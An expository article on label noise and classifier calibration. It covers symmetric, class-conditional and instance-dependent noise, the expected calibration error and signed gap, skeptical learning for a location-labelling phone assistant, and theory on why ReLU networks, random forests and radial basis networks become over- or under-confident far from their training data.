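# Label noise, over-confidence and behaviour far from the training data

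## What label noise and over-confidence are

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and it usually learns how from examples that people have labelled. Some of those labels are wrong, and researchers call the wrong ones label noise. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer they give, and a classifier is over-confident when those probabilities are higher than the share of its answers that are right. Wrong labels can cause extra mistakes and can also shift the probabilities, though not always in the direction one would guess. A system that uses its own probabilities to decide when to ask a person for help may then ask at the wrong moments.

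*Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a phone assistant that reminds its user to take her insulin. To choose a useful moment, the assistant has to infer whether she is at home, what she is doing and who is with her, using only sensor readings such as GPS coordinates and nearby Bluetooth devices. The manufacturer can't define the classes in advance, because each user's home is a different place. The user has to name the places herself, and she adds more as she goes somewhere new. *Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a later version for university students, in which an app asked "Where are you now?" every half hour and paired each answer with the sensor readings from that half hour.

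People fairly often answer such questions badly. According to the 2025 paper, they may be inattentive, misunderstand the question, or give the answer that looks good. For example, a student in a bar at two in the afternoon may well tap "university" to look good. *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge* (Zeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports earlier experiments of this sort with students, in which mistakes were pervasive and behaviour differed greatly between students.

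### Three kinds of label noise

The clean label of an example is its correct label, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Researchers classify label noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the standard definitions.

Under symmetric noise, each label is wrong with the same probability δ, and the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With K classes, each wrong class therefore has probability δ/(K − 1). If the assistant distinguishes three places (home, university, elsewhere) and the user taps the wrong answer one time in five, a reading from home is labelled "university" one time in ten and "elsewhere" one time in ten. Many experiments use symmetric noise because it is easy to generate and analyse.

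With class-conditional noise, how often a label is wrong and which wrong label appears depend on the true class. The student in the bar, for example, reports perhaps 30% of his "elsewhere" half hours as "university" but almost never gets "home" wrong. The transition matrix is a table of these probabilities, with one row per true class. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) deliberately corrupted the training labels of a small text classifier called Laya. They regard class-conditional noise as the harder case because the wrong labels agree with one another. When the same mistake appears many times, the training data give a learner little evidence that it is a mistake.

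With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies between examples of the same class. The dentist's waiting room and the café on the edge of campus are both "elsewhere", but the user never mislabels the waiting room and sometimes mislabels the café. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani deliberately produce this kind of noise by degrading images. As they lower the contrast of a photograph of a dog, the fur, snout and ears fade until only a silhouette remains, and "cat" becomes a plausible label.

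Human mistakes look most like this last kind. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), a study of labels that people gave to standard image collections, found that annotators were more likely to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. Results obtained with symmetric noise therefore need some care when applied to the phone assistant. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) reports noise rates for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after three people had labelled each picture. A majority vote leaves 9% of the labels wrong, picking one of the three at random leaves 17% wrong, and picking the worst of the three leaves 40% wrong. The pictures and annotators are the same in all three cases, so the noise rate of human labels depends partly on how someone combines them.

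### Confidence, calibration and the direction of the error

Suppose the assistant gives "university" a probability of 0.7, "home" 0.2 and "elsewhere" 0.1. Its answer is "university", and its confidence is the probability of that answer, 0.7. A learner is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be right, and likewise at every other level. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, use a stricter definition, in which the probabilities of all the classes have to match the observed frequencies. Most experiments check only the top answer. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a learner that is right 40% of the time and always reports 0.4 is perfectly calibrated even though most of its answers are wrong.

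Two predictions rarely share exactly the same confidence, so in practice one sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence and compares averages. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, whose grouped form Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, trace to work by Naeini and colleagues in 2015:

ECE = sum over groups g of (n_g / N) × | accuracy_g − confidence_g |

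Here N is the number of predictions, n_g is the number in group g, accuracy_g is the share of that group's answers that are right, and confidence_g is the group's average confidence.

Suppose the assistant makes ten predictions. It gives five of them a confidence of 0.9, and three of those are right, so the group's accuracy is 0.6 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.7, and three of those are right, so the gap is 0.1. Each group holds half the predictions, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

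The ECE formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so an under-confident assistant could also have an ECE of 0.20. The signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over all the predictions, is positive for over-confidence and negative for under-confidence. The table compares the assistant just described (A) with two others that have the same ECE.

| Assistant | First five predictions | Other five predictions | ECE | Signed gap |
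|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | confidence 0.9, three right | confidence 0.7, three right | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| B | confidence 0.7, five right | confidence 0.5, three right | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| C | confidence 0.8, three right | confidence 0.6, four right | 0.20 | 0 |

A's probabilities should be lower and B's higher, so a correction that helps A would make B worse. C's signed gap is zero because an over-confident group and an under-confident group cancel, so only the ECE shows that C is miscalibrated. One needs both the signed gap and the ECE, and preferably the gap for each group as well.

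This confusion happens with real models. The documentation for Laya reported an ECE of 0.213 and suggested that the model was over-confident. When *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested the released model, mean confidence was 0.553 and accuracy was 0.767, a signed gap of −0.214, so the model was under-confident by about the reported amount. Khan and Misri, who trained Laya further on their own examples, got a signed gap of +6.6 percentage points with clean labels and −4.6 points with corrupted ones. The ECE hardly changed, from 7.0% to 6.4%, so anyone who looked at it alone would have concluded that the noise did not affect confidence. Real models also show the kind of cancellation that affects assistant C. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) finds an overall signed gap of only +0.027 for Laya, but on questions with eleven or more options, the 240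 answers with confidence above 0.8 were over-confident by 0.23.

ECE is also biased. Berta and colleagues note that the grouped estimate tends to be too high, and that even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. In the ten-prediction example above, accuracy among five predictions can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, so the accuracy of a group with a confidence of 0.9 must differ from its confidence by at least 0.1, however good the model is. Errors in the test labels distort the score further because they change the measured accuracy but not the confidence, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out.

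### What "far from the training data" means

A low ECE on familiar places is weak evidence of how the assistant will do in a place it has no examples of. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data lack altogether, and what counts as a kind depends on the sort of data. Tuesday's reading from the kitchen table is new but not out-of-distribution, because the training data include dozens of others from the same table.

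When the data are numbers, distance can measure how far a new example is from earlier ones. Each half hour of sensor readings becomes a list of numbers, which is a point in space. In their 2020 simulations, Bontempelli and colleagues used points on a plane and a similarity score that falls off like a bell curve, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two points and ℓ is a length scale that they set to 2. Two points 2 units apart score 0.61. At 6 units the score is 0.01, so an old example has almost no influence on a new one. Someone has to choose ℓ and decide how many metres of GPS distance count as much as one more Bluetooth device, so the line between near and far is partly a design decision.

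Pixel-by-pixel distance works poorly for images, because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes most of its pixel values without changing what it shows. Researchers usually use a second collection of pictures instead. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues train classifiers on collections such as CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, and then show them photographs of house numbers, handwritten digits and surface textures. Researchers call these pictures "far" because they differ from the training pictures in both appearance and meaning. A classifier whose only classes are animals and vehicles cannot label a house number correctly, so any high confidence is misplaced.

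What counts as far from the training data is less settled for text. Khan and Misri list four ways a message could fall outside their training data: a different program might have written it, the phrasing might follow another style, the question might offer other answer options, or it might come from real customers. They tested none of these. One language model wrote both their training messages and their test messages, so their figures describe Laya's calibration on messages similar to its training data. Any of the four changes could matter, and no single measure of distance covers them all.

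### Asking when unsure, objecting when sure

An assistant that asked for a label about every half hour indefinitely would collect plenty of labels but drive its user away, so skeptical learning, the scheme in the 2020 paper, uses the learner's confidence to decide when to ask. When a sensor reading arrives, the learner predicts where the user is. If its confidence is low, it makes a label request, which asks the user for her location. If her answer differs from the prediction, the learner compares its confidence in the prediction with its confidence in her label. If its confidence in the prediction is much higher, it makes a challenge, which asks her to reconsider. The learner then adds her second answer to the training data, whatever it is, and updates. The scheme accepts this answer because it assumes a cooperative user whose errors come mostly from passing inattention.

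Both decisions depend on the learner's confidence, so errors in confidence lead to errors in behaviour. Suppose the user joins a gym across town and an over-confident learner predicts "university" with a confidence of 0.97. It doesn't request a label, which is known as refusal to ask. The gym never enters the training data, so the learner has no reason to be less confident the following week. Bontempelli and colleagues attribute this problem to the random forest in the original version of the scheme, a learner that averages the votes of many decision trees and can be very confident far from any example.

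The other failure is that the learner keeps challenging the user, however reliable her answers have been so far. For example, she reports that she is at the gym, the learner challenges her answer because it confidently predicts that she is at the university, and the same thing happens on Thursday. Bontempelli and colleagues expect this to overload users and drive them away.

These two failures arise in somewhat different circumstances. In the 2020 algorithm, the learner can challenge a label only after requesting it, so a learner that never requests labels never challenges any. Repeated challenges need a steady supply of labels, such as answers to a diary question every half hour. Early label noise can also have the opposite effect and make the learner challenge too little. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) observes that a learner is unsure of everything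 at the start and accepts wrong labels, and that each one makes it more likely to trust similar wrong labels later.

In this work on interactive learners, "refusal" first meant a learner's failure to request a label because it was already confident. To people who use chatbots, the word means that a language model declines to do what someone requests. The person who made the request can see that kind of refusal, but the user of the phone assistant may never find out that there was a question to ask. Evidence about one kind of refusal doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

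### Which way does label noise push confidence?

Bontempelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that noise can make a learner either under-confident or over-confident, and the rest of the literature is divided between these two effects. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) analyse a network that has memorised its noisy labels and find that its confidence is 1 everywhere, so its ECE equals its error rate. Their analysis makes the idealised assumption that the training set covers every possible input, but over-confidence also appears in experiments. *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) reports over-confident predictions on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, from a training method designed to cope with wrong labels.

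Label noise can also make a network under-confident. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, found this after giving each training label in a 100-class image dataset a 30% chance of corruption. Olmin and Lindsten flipped labels with probability 0.2 in a small two-class problem. The network became visibly less certain, though its accuracy barely changed, at 0.984 compared with 0.992 for clean labels. Khan and Misri's noisy runs were also all under-confident.

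Zhao and colleagues hint that label noise can push confidence either above or below accuracy. They argue that a network trained until it fits every label becomes over-confident, but the network they trained on noisy labels did not reach that point.

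## What theory says about confidence after training on wrong labels

Wrong labels can make a learner under-confident or over-confident, depending mostly on how closely it fits them. A learner that matches how often each label appears among similar examples tends to be under-confident about clean labels, while one that fits every label, including the wrong ones, tends to be over-confident. A large network can move from the first state to the second during training, so its confidence depends heavily on when training stops.

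Both effects come from the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise in training. The loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability that the learner gives to the recorded label. If the assistant gives "university" a probability of 0.9 and "home" 0.1, its loss is 0.11 when the recorded label is "university" and 2.30 when it is "home". The loss doesn't depend on the clean label, because the learner has only the recorded one.

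### Matching the noisy frequencies

Suppose the assistant has a thousand identical readings from one café. The clean label is always "elsewhere", but the user tapped something else for 200 of them. Because the readings are identical, the assistant has to give them all the same probabilities, and the average loss is lowest when "elsewhere" gets 0.8. Its answer is then right every time, but its confidence is only 0.8.

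The same holds for cross-entropy in general. Given unlimited data, a flexible enough learner minimises the expected loss only by predicting the true label probabilities. When some labels are wrong, these are the probabilities of the recorded labels, which Olmin and Lindsten derive from those of the clean labels. Let g_k be the probability that an input's clean label is class k, with K classes and a noise rate of δ as before. The noise rate may now vary from input to input, but a wrong label must be equally likely to be any of the other classes.

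An input can get the recorded label k in two ways. Its clean label may be k and survive, which has probability (1 − δ) × g_k. Or its clean label may be another class and the mistake may happen to land on k, which has probability (1 − g_k) × δ/(K − 1). Adding these and collecting terms gives the noisy class probability:

noisy g_k = (1 − δK/(K − 1)) × g_k + δ/(K − 1)

With 10 classes and 40% symmetric noise, the multiplier is 0.556 and the added constant is 0.044. A learner whose confidence should be 1 therefore outputs 0.556 + 0.044 = 0.6.

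| Clean probability of the top class | Noisy probability | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 (all classes equally likely) | 0.10 | 0 |

The multiplier is positive as long as δ is below (K − 1)/K, which is 0.9 for ten classes, so the most probable class stays the most probable. Olmin and Lindsten conclude that the decision boundary, where the answer changes from one class to another, is the same as with clean labels. They also prove that the noisy probabilities are not calibrated for clean labels. Their proof shows that the top class's clean probability is at least as high as its noisy one, and the two are equal only where there is no noise or all classes are equally likely. A learner that matched the noisy probabilities exactly would therefore be as accurate as possible but under-confident.

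Testing this learner on labels with the same noise would not reveal its miscalibration. In the ten-class example, its answers match the noisy test labels 60% of the time and its confidence is 0.6, so the ECE is 0. On clean test labels, the ECE is 0.4.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lemma that treats training noise and test noise separately. In their setup there are only two possible inputs, one for each class and equally common, and the training noise rate can differ between them. With unlimited data, a linear classifier's confidence on each input is 1 minus that input's training noise rate, and its accuracy is 1 minus the test noise rate. If 30% of the first class's training labels, 10% of the second's and 10% of the test labels are wrong, the classifier is under-confident by 0.2 on the first class and calibrated on the second. Training noise that differs between classes can therefore leave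 a learner well calibrated on some answers and badly calibrated on others.

Label errors do more harm when they favour one class. Leaving "home" aside, suppose that the student who reports 30% of his "elsewhere" half hours as "university" never makes the opposite mistake. In some half hours the sensor readings are ambiguous, and the clean label is "elsewhere" with probability 0.6 and "university" with probability 0.4. The recorded label is then "elsewhere" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and "university" with probability 0.58. A learner that matches these frequencies answers "university" with confidence 0.58 but is right 40% of the time, so it is over-confident by 0.18.

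*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives the general rule for two classes. If a share ρ₀ of class 0 labels and a share ρ₁ of class 1 labels are wrong, the learner switches its answer to class 1 when the clean probability of that class reaches (½ − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) instead of ½. With "elsewhere" as class 1, this threshold is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for the student. The shift disappears when the two rates are equal. Feng and colleagues observe that noise changes the best answer mostly on ambiguous inputs. But the student's habit also affects confidence in answers that stay correct. If the clean probability of "university" is 0.6, its noisy probability is 0.72, which is 0.12 too high. The rule that matching noisy frequencies leads to under-confidence therefore holds only when wrong labels are spread evenly or nearly so.

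### Fitting every label

Real readings are almost never identical. On one visit to the café the GPS signal is a little weaker, and on another the phone picks up one more Bluetooth device. A large enough network can use these small differences to predict the recorded label for each of the thousand readings, including the 200 wrong ones. Fitting every training label exactly is called interpolation, and once a network does this, conflicting labels no longer hold down its confidence.

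A classifier computes a score for each class, and the further one score is ahead of the rest, the closer that class's probability is to 1. With two classes, a lead of s gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the recorded label of a training example leads by 2, its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. If training then doubles all the scores, the lead becomes 4, the probability 0.98 and the loss 0.018. Doubling them again lowers the loss to 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so scaling the scores up further always lowers it slightly.

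Larger scores increase the loss on an example that the learner gets wrong. If the recorded label's score trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and doubling the scores twice raises it to 4.02 and then 8.00. While some labels remain unfitted, these rising losses limit how large the scores can usefully become. Once the learner fits every label, larger scores no longer increase the loss on any training example. As Zhao and colleagues point out, training can then push the loss towards zero just by scaling up the scores. Feng and colleagues give the slope of the loss with respect to each class's score. For the recorded label, the slope is its probability minus 1, and for every other class it is that class's probability. The slopes are therefore all zero only when the recorded label has a probability of exactly 1.

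Scaling up the scores doesn't change which one is highest, so accuracy on new inputs stays the same while confidence rises towards 1.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, describe the extreme case for logistic regression, a two-class classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the input's features. If some choice of weights fits every training label, no best choice exists, because scaling up those weights always lowers the loss. The weights grow without limit, and the output approaches a step from 0 to 1.

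A nearest-neighbour learner, which copies the label of the training example closest to the new input, reaches the same state without training. Suppose there are two classes, 20% of the labels are wrong, and the data are dense enough that the nearest example has the same clean label as the new input. If confidence is the share of neighbours that agree with the answer, it is always 1, because there is only one neighbour. The copied label is right 80% of the time, so the learner is over-confident by 0.2. Nikolaou proves a more general version, in which the answer behaves like a fresh draw of a noisy label as the data grow. If the test labels also have 20% noise, the answer matches the test label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The measured over-confidence is then 0.32.

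Letting more neighbours vote reverses the error. The table shows results for the same data and noise, with confidence measured as the winning side's share of the votes.

| Neighbours that vote | Mean confidence | Accuracy on clean labels | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.90 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.94 | −0.13 |
| 25 | 0.80 | above 0.99 | −0.20 |

With 25 neighbours, a typical vote is 20 to 5. The majority is almost certain to be right, but its share is only 0.8, the noisy frequency from the café example. Here the number of neighbours alone determines whether confidence is too high or too low, so the effect of 20% label noise on confidence depends on the kind of learner.

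### How training moves from one to the other

A network has no fixed number of neighbours, but the length of training has a similar effect. Olmin and Lindsten divide training into two phases. In the first, which they call convergent, the network's predictions approach the probabilities of the recorded labels. In the second, the network begins to fit individual labels and its predictions drift away from those probabilities. Olmin and Lindsten assume this pattern rather than prove it, and they do not specify how close the predictions get before they drift away. They cite earlier observations in support, which found that large networks tend to learn general patterns before they fit noisy examples.

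In the ten-class example, with 40% symmetric noise and clean labels that are never in doubt, a network that completed the first phase perfectly would have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 1, so the signed gap would be −0.4. Under Feng and colleagues' idealised assumptions, a network that has memorised the whole training set by the end of the second phase has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of about 0.6, so the gap is +0.4. If the gap changes gradually, it passes through zero in between, perhaps only because errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did for assistant C.

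Olmin and Lindsten also trained a small network on images of handwritten digits with 0%, 30% and 50% symmetric noise. Within 500 passes through the data, it fitted nearly all the training labels at every noise level. With noisy labels, its accuracy on clean test images fell as training went on. This supports the idea of a second phase, but the experiment tracked only accuracy, so it doesn't show what happens to confidence during that phase. Olmin and Lindsten found that a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels can overfit too.

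In practice, people often end training before the second phase has gone far. This early stopping usually happens when the learner does best on examples held back for checking, before it fits every label. Zhao and colleagues consider early stopping the key source of the under-confidence they measured on the 100-class images. With corrupted labels, accuracy on the held-back images peaked at pass 61, compared with pass 172 for clean labels. If they are right, the most accurate version of a network trained on noisy labels tends to be under-confident.

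*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves a similar result for logistic regression with more weights than training examples. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, gives a calibrated classifier if stopped early and an uncalibrated one if run to its limit. The theorem holds whenever the labels follow a logistic model. Such labels are random but not corrupted, so "calibrated" here refers to the same kind of labels as in the training data. If the labels were corrupted evenly, the target would be the noisy probabilities, and a learner that reached them would be under-confident about the clean labels.

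### Over-confidence without wrong labels

A classifier can become over-confident even when all its training labels are correct. Zhao and colleagues construct a problem in which one classifier has n training examples and another has 30n. With high probability, the classifier with more data makes no mistakes, while the other makes some because its smaller sample left out a few rare features. Both end up almost certain about every input, so their confidence doesn't reflect the difference in accuracy.

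Bai and colleagues show that logistic regression is over-confident even when it fits the right kind of model to plenty of data, so too little data for the size of the model cannot be the full explanation. In their analysis, each label is a random draw from a logistic model with d weights, and the number of examples n is much larger than d. Among inputs to which the fitted classifier gives a probability p, for any p between 0.5 and 1, the share it classifies correctly is below p. The gap is roughly proportional to d/n, so ten times as many examples reduce it to about a tenth.

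The reason is that the fitted weights differ from the true ones in both length and direction. Write w for the true weights, v for the fitted weights, θ for the angle between them, σ for the function that turns a score into a probability, and Z for a random number from the standard bell curve. Bai and colleagues start from an exact expression for the over-confidence at p:

p − average over Z of σ( (|w|/|v|) × cos θ × σ⁻¹(p) + |w| × sin θ × Z )

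Suppose the true weights have length 1, the fitted weights are 20% too long, and cos θ is 0.9. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a fitted score of 2.2. Inputs with that score have true scores that average 2.2 × 0.9/1.2 = 1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The true scores vary around that average, and because σ flattens near 1, scores below the average lower accuracy more than scores above it raise it. This reduces accuracy to about 0.83, so the classifier is over-confident by 0.07.

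The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and lets n and d grow together, but the result seems to hold more widely. In simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the classifier was over-confident at every sample size, by almost exactly the predicted amount. A multi-class version was also over-confident on photographs from five of the CIFAR-10 classes, with 25,000 training images and 3,072 features for each. The theorem applies to fits with no penalty on large weights, however, and Bai and colleagues expect such a penalty to reduce the error in general. They also construct a curve that makes the classifier under-confident when it replaces σ, although only for probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.51.

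If a learner is over-confident after training on noisy labels, the noise may have contributed little to the over-confidence. The only way to find out is to train the same learner on clean labels and compare the results.

### Fitting the noise and still predicting well

Some learners can fit all their noisy labels and still predict about as well as possible on new inputs. This is called benign overfitting. Other learners, such as the nearest-neighbour learner, repeat the wrong labels they have memorised.

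Nikolaou shows the range with an artificial problem. Each input has one informative feature with eight possible values and 16 random bits unrelated to the label. On average, 15% of the labels are wrong. Five learners each fit nearly all of their 4,096 training labels. On new inputs, the nearest-neighbour learner's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by 0.125 and a single decision tree's by 0.131, but a random forest's by only 0.005.

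The best result, 0.001, comes from a learner that Nikolaou built to make the point. It stores every training input in a table with its label, and returns that label, right or wrong, if the input appears again. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same informative feature. There are more than half a million possible inputs, so a new one is almost never in the table, and the memorised mistakes almost never affect the answers. Similarly, each tree in the random forest memorises labels, but averaging over many trees smooths out their effect on new inputs.

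In Nikolaou's terms, all learners that interpolate *store* the same amount of label noise, about 2,437 bits in this example, but differ in how much of it they *express*. To measure expression, one retrains the learner many times on fresh data and records its answer to the same new input each time. If the answer never changes, the particular label mistakes did not affect it. The nearest-neighbour learner expresses 0.642 bits per answer and the forest 0.045. Overfitting is "benign" if expression vanishes as the data grow and the learner's most frequent answer is the best one. It is "tempered" if expression settles at a fixed level, as with the nearest neighbour, and "catastrophic" if even the most frequent answer stays wrong for some share of inputs.

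Real networks often do not overfit benignly. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The first overfitted benignly, but the second did worse on held-back images as it continued to fit the training labels. They suspected this was due to label errors, which are known to occur in ImageNet, combined with a network that is not very large for the amount of data. The ImageNet network has around ten million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

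Wen and colleagues' theorem concerns a simpler problem, a linear classifier separating two clouds of points. If the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the number of examples, flipping a fixed share of the labels keeps the final error above some positive constant, however much data there is. The error shrinks towards zero if the labels are clean, or if training on noisy labels is stopped at the right time. Earlier proofs of benign overfitting with noisy labels had assumed many more parameters than examples. Wen and colleagues then tested the prediction on networks by corrupting CIFAR-10 labels. Accuracy on held-out images rose at first and then fell sharply. With 20% noise, widening the network improved the final accuracy but left the best accuracy during training about the same.

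Nikolaou's analysis and Wen and colleagues' theorem are both about which answer a learner gives, and a good answer can come with almost any confidence. At a bus stop on the edge of campus, for example, the same readings might come from "university" 70% of the time and from "elsewhere" 30%, with no labelling mistakes. The best possible learner answers "university" and is right 70% of the time. A learner that interpolates may give the same answer, and so match that accuracy, but if long training has pushed its confidence to 0.99, it is over-confident by 0.29.

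The opposite can happen where the clean label is certain. At the café, a learner that has memorised the 200 mistakes but answers "elsewhere" to every new reading with 0.99 confidence is almost perfectly calibrated on clean labels. The learner that matched the noisy frequencies gives the same answers, but its confidence is 0.2 too low.

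## What theory says about confidence far from the training data

The theory so far concerns new inputs that resemble the training examples. When the phone assistant's user joins a gym across town, no training example is close to the new readings, so the assistant's confidence depends on how its learner extrapolates from the training examples. Four common kinds of learner extrapolate differently.

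| Learner | Confidence far from all training examples | Effect there of a wrong label at the edge of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | tends to 1 | may change which class wins, and how soon |
| Random forest | stays as it was at the edge | lasts at any distance |
| Radial basis network | returns to an equal share for each class | fades |
| Gaussian process | returns to an equal share for each class | fades |

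All of this happens with clean labels too, so high confidence in an unfamiliar place is not in itself a sign of label noise.

### ReLU networks

Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, every class's score is a linear function of the input. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region a single linear formula gives each class's score.

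Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what happens when one multiplies an input x by an ever larger factor α, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each class's score changes by a fixed amount per unit of distance, and the class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others without limit. If f_k is the score of that class, then

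limit as α → ∞ of exp(f_k(αx)) / (sum over classes r of exp(f_r(αx))) = 1

The left-hand side is the usual formula for turning scores into a probability. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would almost never violate.

Suppose that, beyond the university, the assistant's score for "university" rises by 0.8 per kilometre and its score for "home" by 0.3. The lead then grows by 0.5 per kilometre. If it starts from zero, the confidence is 0.88 after 4 kilometres, 0.993 after 10 and 0.99995 after 20. The assistant has no examples from this region, and it predicts "university" only because that score happened to be rising faster where the data ended.

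A common correction for over-confidence divides all the scores by a constant, called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the lead grows by 0.25 per kilometre, so the confidence reaches 0.993 after 20 kilometres instead of 10, but it still approaches 1. Withholding answers below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because the distant answers easily exceed it.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Hein and colleagues still tried the construction on images of random noise, multiplying them by a growing factor until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but after the researchers moved those values back into it, the classifier still had more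 than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images.

Less artificial pictures give a milder result. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predicted probabilities tended to move towards the overall frequencies of the training labels, which are the best guess for a learner that cannot see the input. In the networks they examined closely, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. These constants alone gave roughly the label frequencies. There were exceptions, including pictures altered to fool the network.

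The two findings are compatible because Kang and colleagues did not study inputs that grow without limit. They rotated pictures, added noise to them or replaced photographs with sketches, and their theoretical analysis assumes inputs of bounded size. Predictions can also stop well short of the label frequencies. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues trained had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test pictures and 0.80 on house numbers, whereas an uninformed guess among ten classes would have a confidence of 0.1. The phone assistant is probably closer to the theorem's case than an image classifier is, because it may have only a few inputs, and some of them, such as distance from home, can go far beyond their range in the training data.

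### Random forests

A decision tree splits the input space into boxes by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. In each box, the probability it gives a class is that class's share of the training examples there. Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, point out that the outermost boxes extend to infinity. A tree therefore gives the same probabilities just beyond the last example as it does any distance further out, and so does a forest of such trees.

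A single wrong label can control every prediction beyond the training data in one direction. Suppose n readings lie along a road whose last stretch is all university, and the user labelled the last reading "home" by mistake. Each tree trains on n readings drawn at random with replacement. The chance that a tree's sample misses the last reading is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.37 unless n is small, so about 63% of the samples include it.

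A fully grown tree keeps splitting until each box contains only one class. If the tree's copy of the training data includes the mislabelled reading, the tree puts a threshold just before it and predicts "home" for everything beyond. If the copy lacks that reading, the outermost example is correctly labelled and the tree predicts "university". About 63% of the copies include the reading, so the forest predicts "home" with a confidence of 0.63 at any distance down the road.

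With the correct label, every tree would have predicted "university" and the forest's confidence would have been 1. The labelling error made the forest less confident, but whether it made calibration worse depends on what lies beyond the training data. If the campus continues, the forest with clean labels is right and perfectly calibrated, while the forest with the wrong label is wrong with a confidence of 0.63. If the road leads to the new gym, both forests are wrong, and the one with clean labels is more over-confident.

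The same reasoning gives the forest's mean confidence when label mistakes are random. Suppose there are two classes and 20% of labels are wrong. The last reading determines the vote of 63% of the trees, the one before it 23%, the one before that 9%, and so on. The last reading always has a majority, so the forest answers with its label, which is wrong 20% of the time where the campus continues. The other 37% of trees each agree with that answer with probability 0.68, the chance that two recorded labels are both right or both wrong. Mean confidence is therefore 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.68 = 0.88 and accuracy is 0.80, so the forest is over-confident by 0.08. At the gym, where accuracy is zero, the same noise reduces over-confidence from 1 to 0.88.

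Bontempelli and colleagues trained a forest with 40% label noise, some of which skeptical learning had corrected. Their plot shows that the forest is very confident far from its training points, but they don't show a forest trained on clean labels for comparison.

### Radial basis networks and Gaussian processes

A radial basis network scores each class by how similar the input is to each training example:

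f_k(x) = sum over examples l of a_kl × exp(−γ × (distance from x to x_l)²)

Here a_kl is the weight that example l has for class k, and γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Far from every example, all the similarities are close to zero, so all the scores are too, and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all examples, and let A be the largest of these totals. Every class's probability is within ε of 1/K if

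r² ≥ (1/γ) × log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

With three classes, γ = 1/8 (which matches the similarity score in the 2020 simulations), ε = 0.05 and A = 10, every probability is between 0.28 and 0.38 once the nearest example is 5.8 units away. Wrong labels can increase A, because giving two close neighbours different labels requires large opposing weights. But the distance depends on A only through its logarithm, so even if noise makes A a hundred times larger, the distance rises only to 8.4 units.

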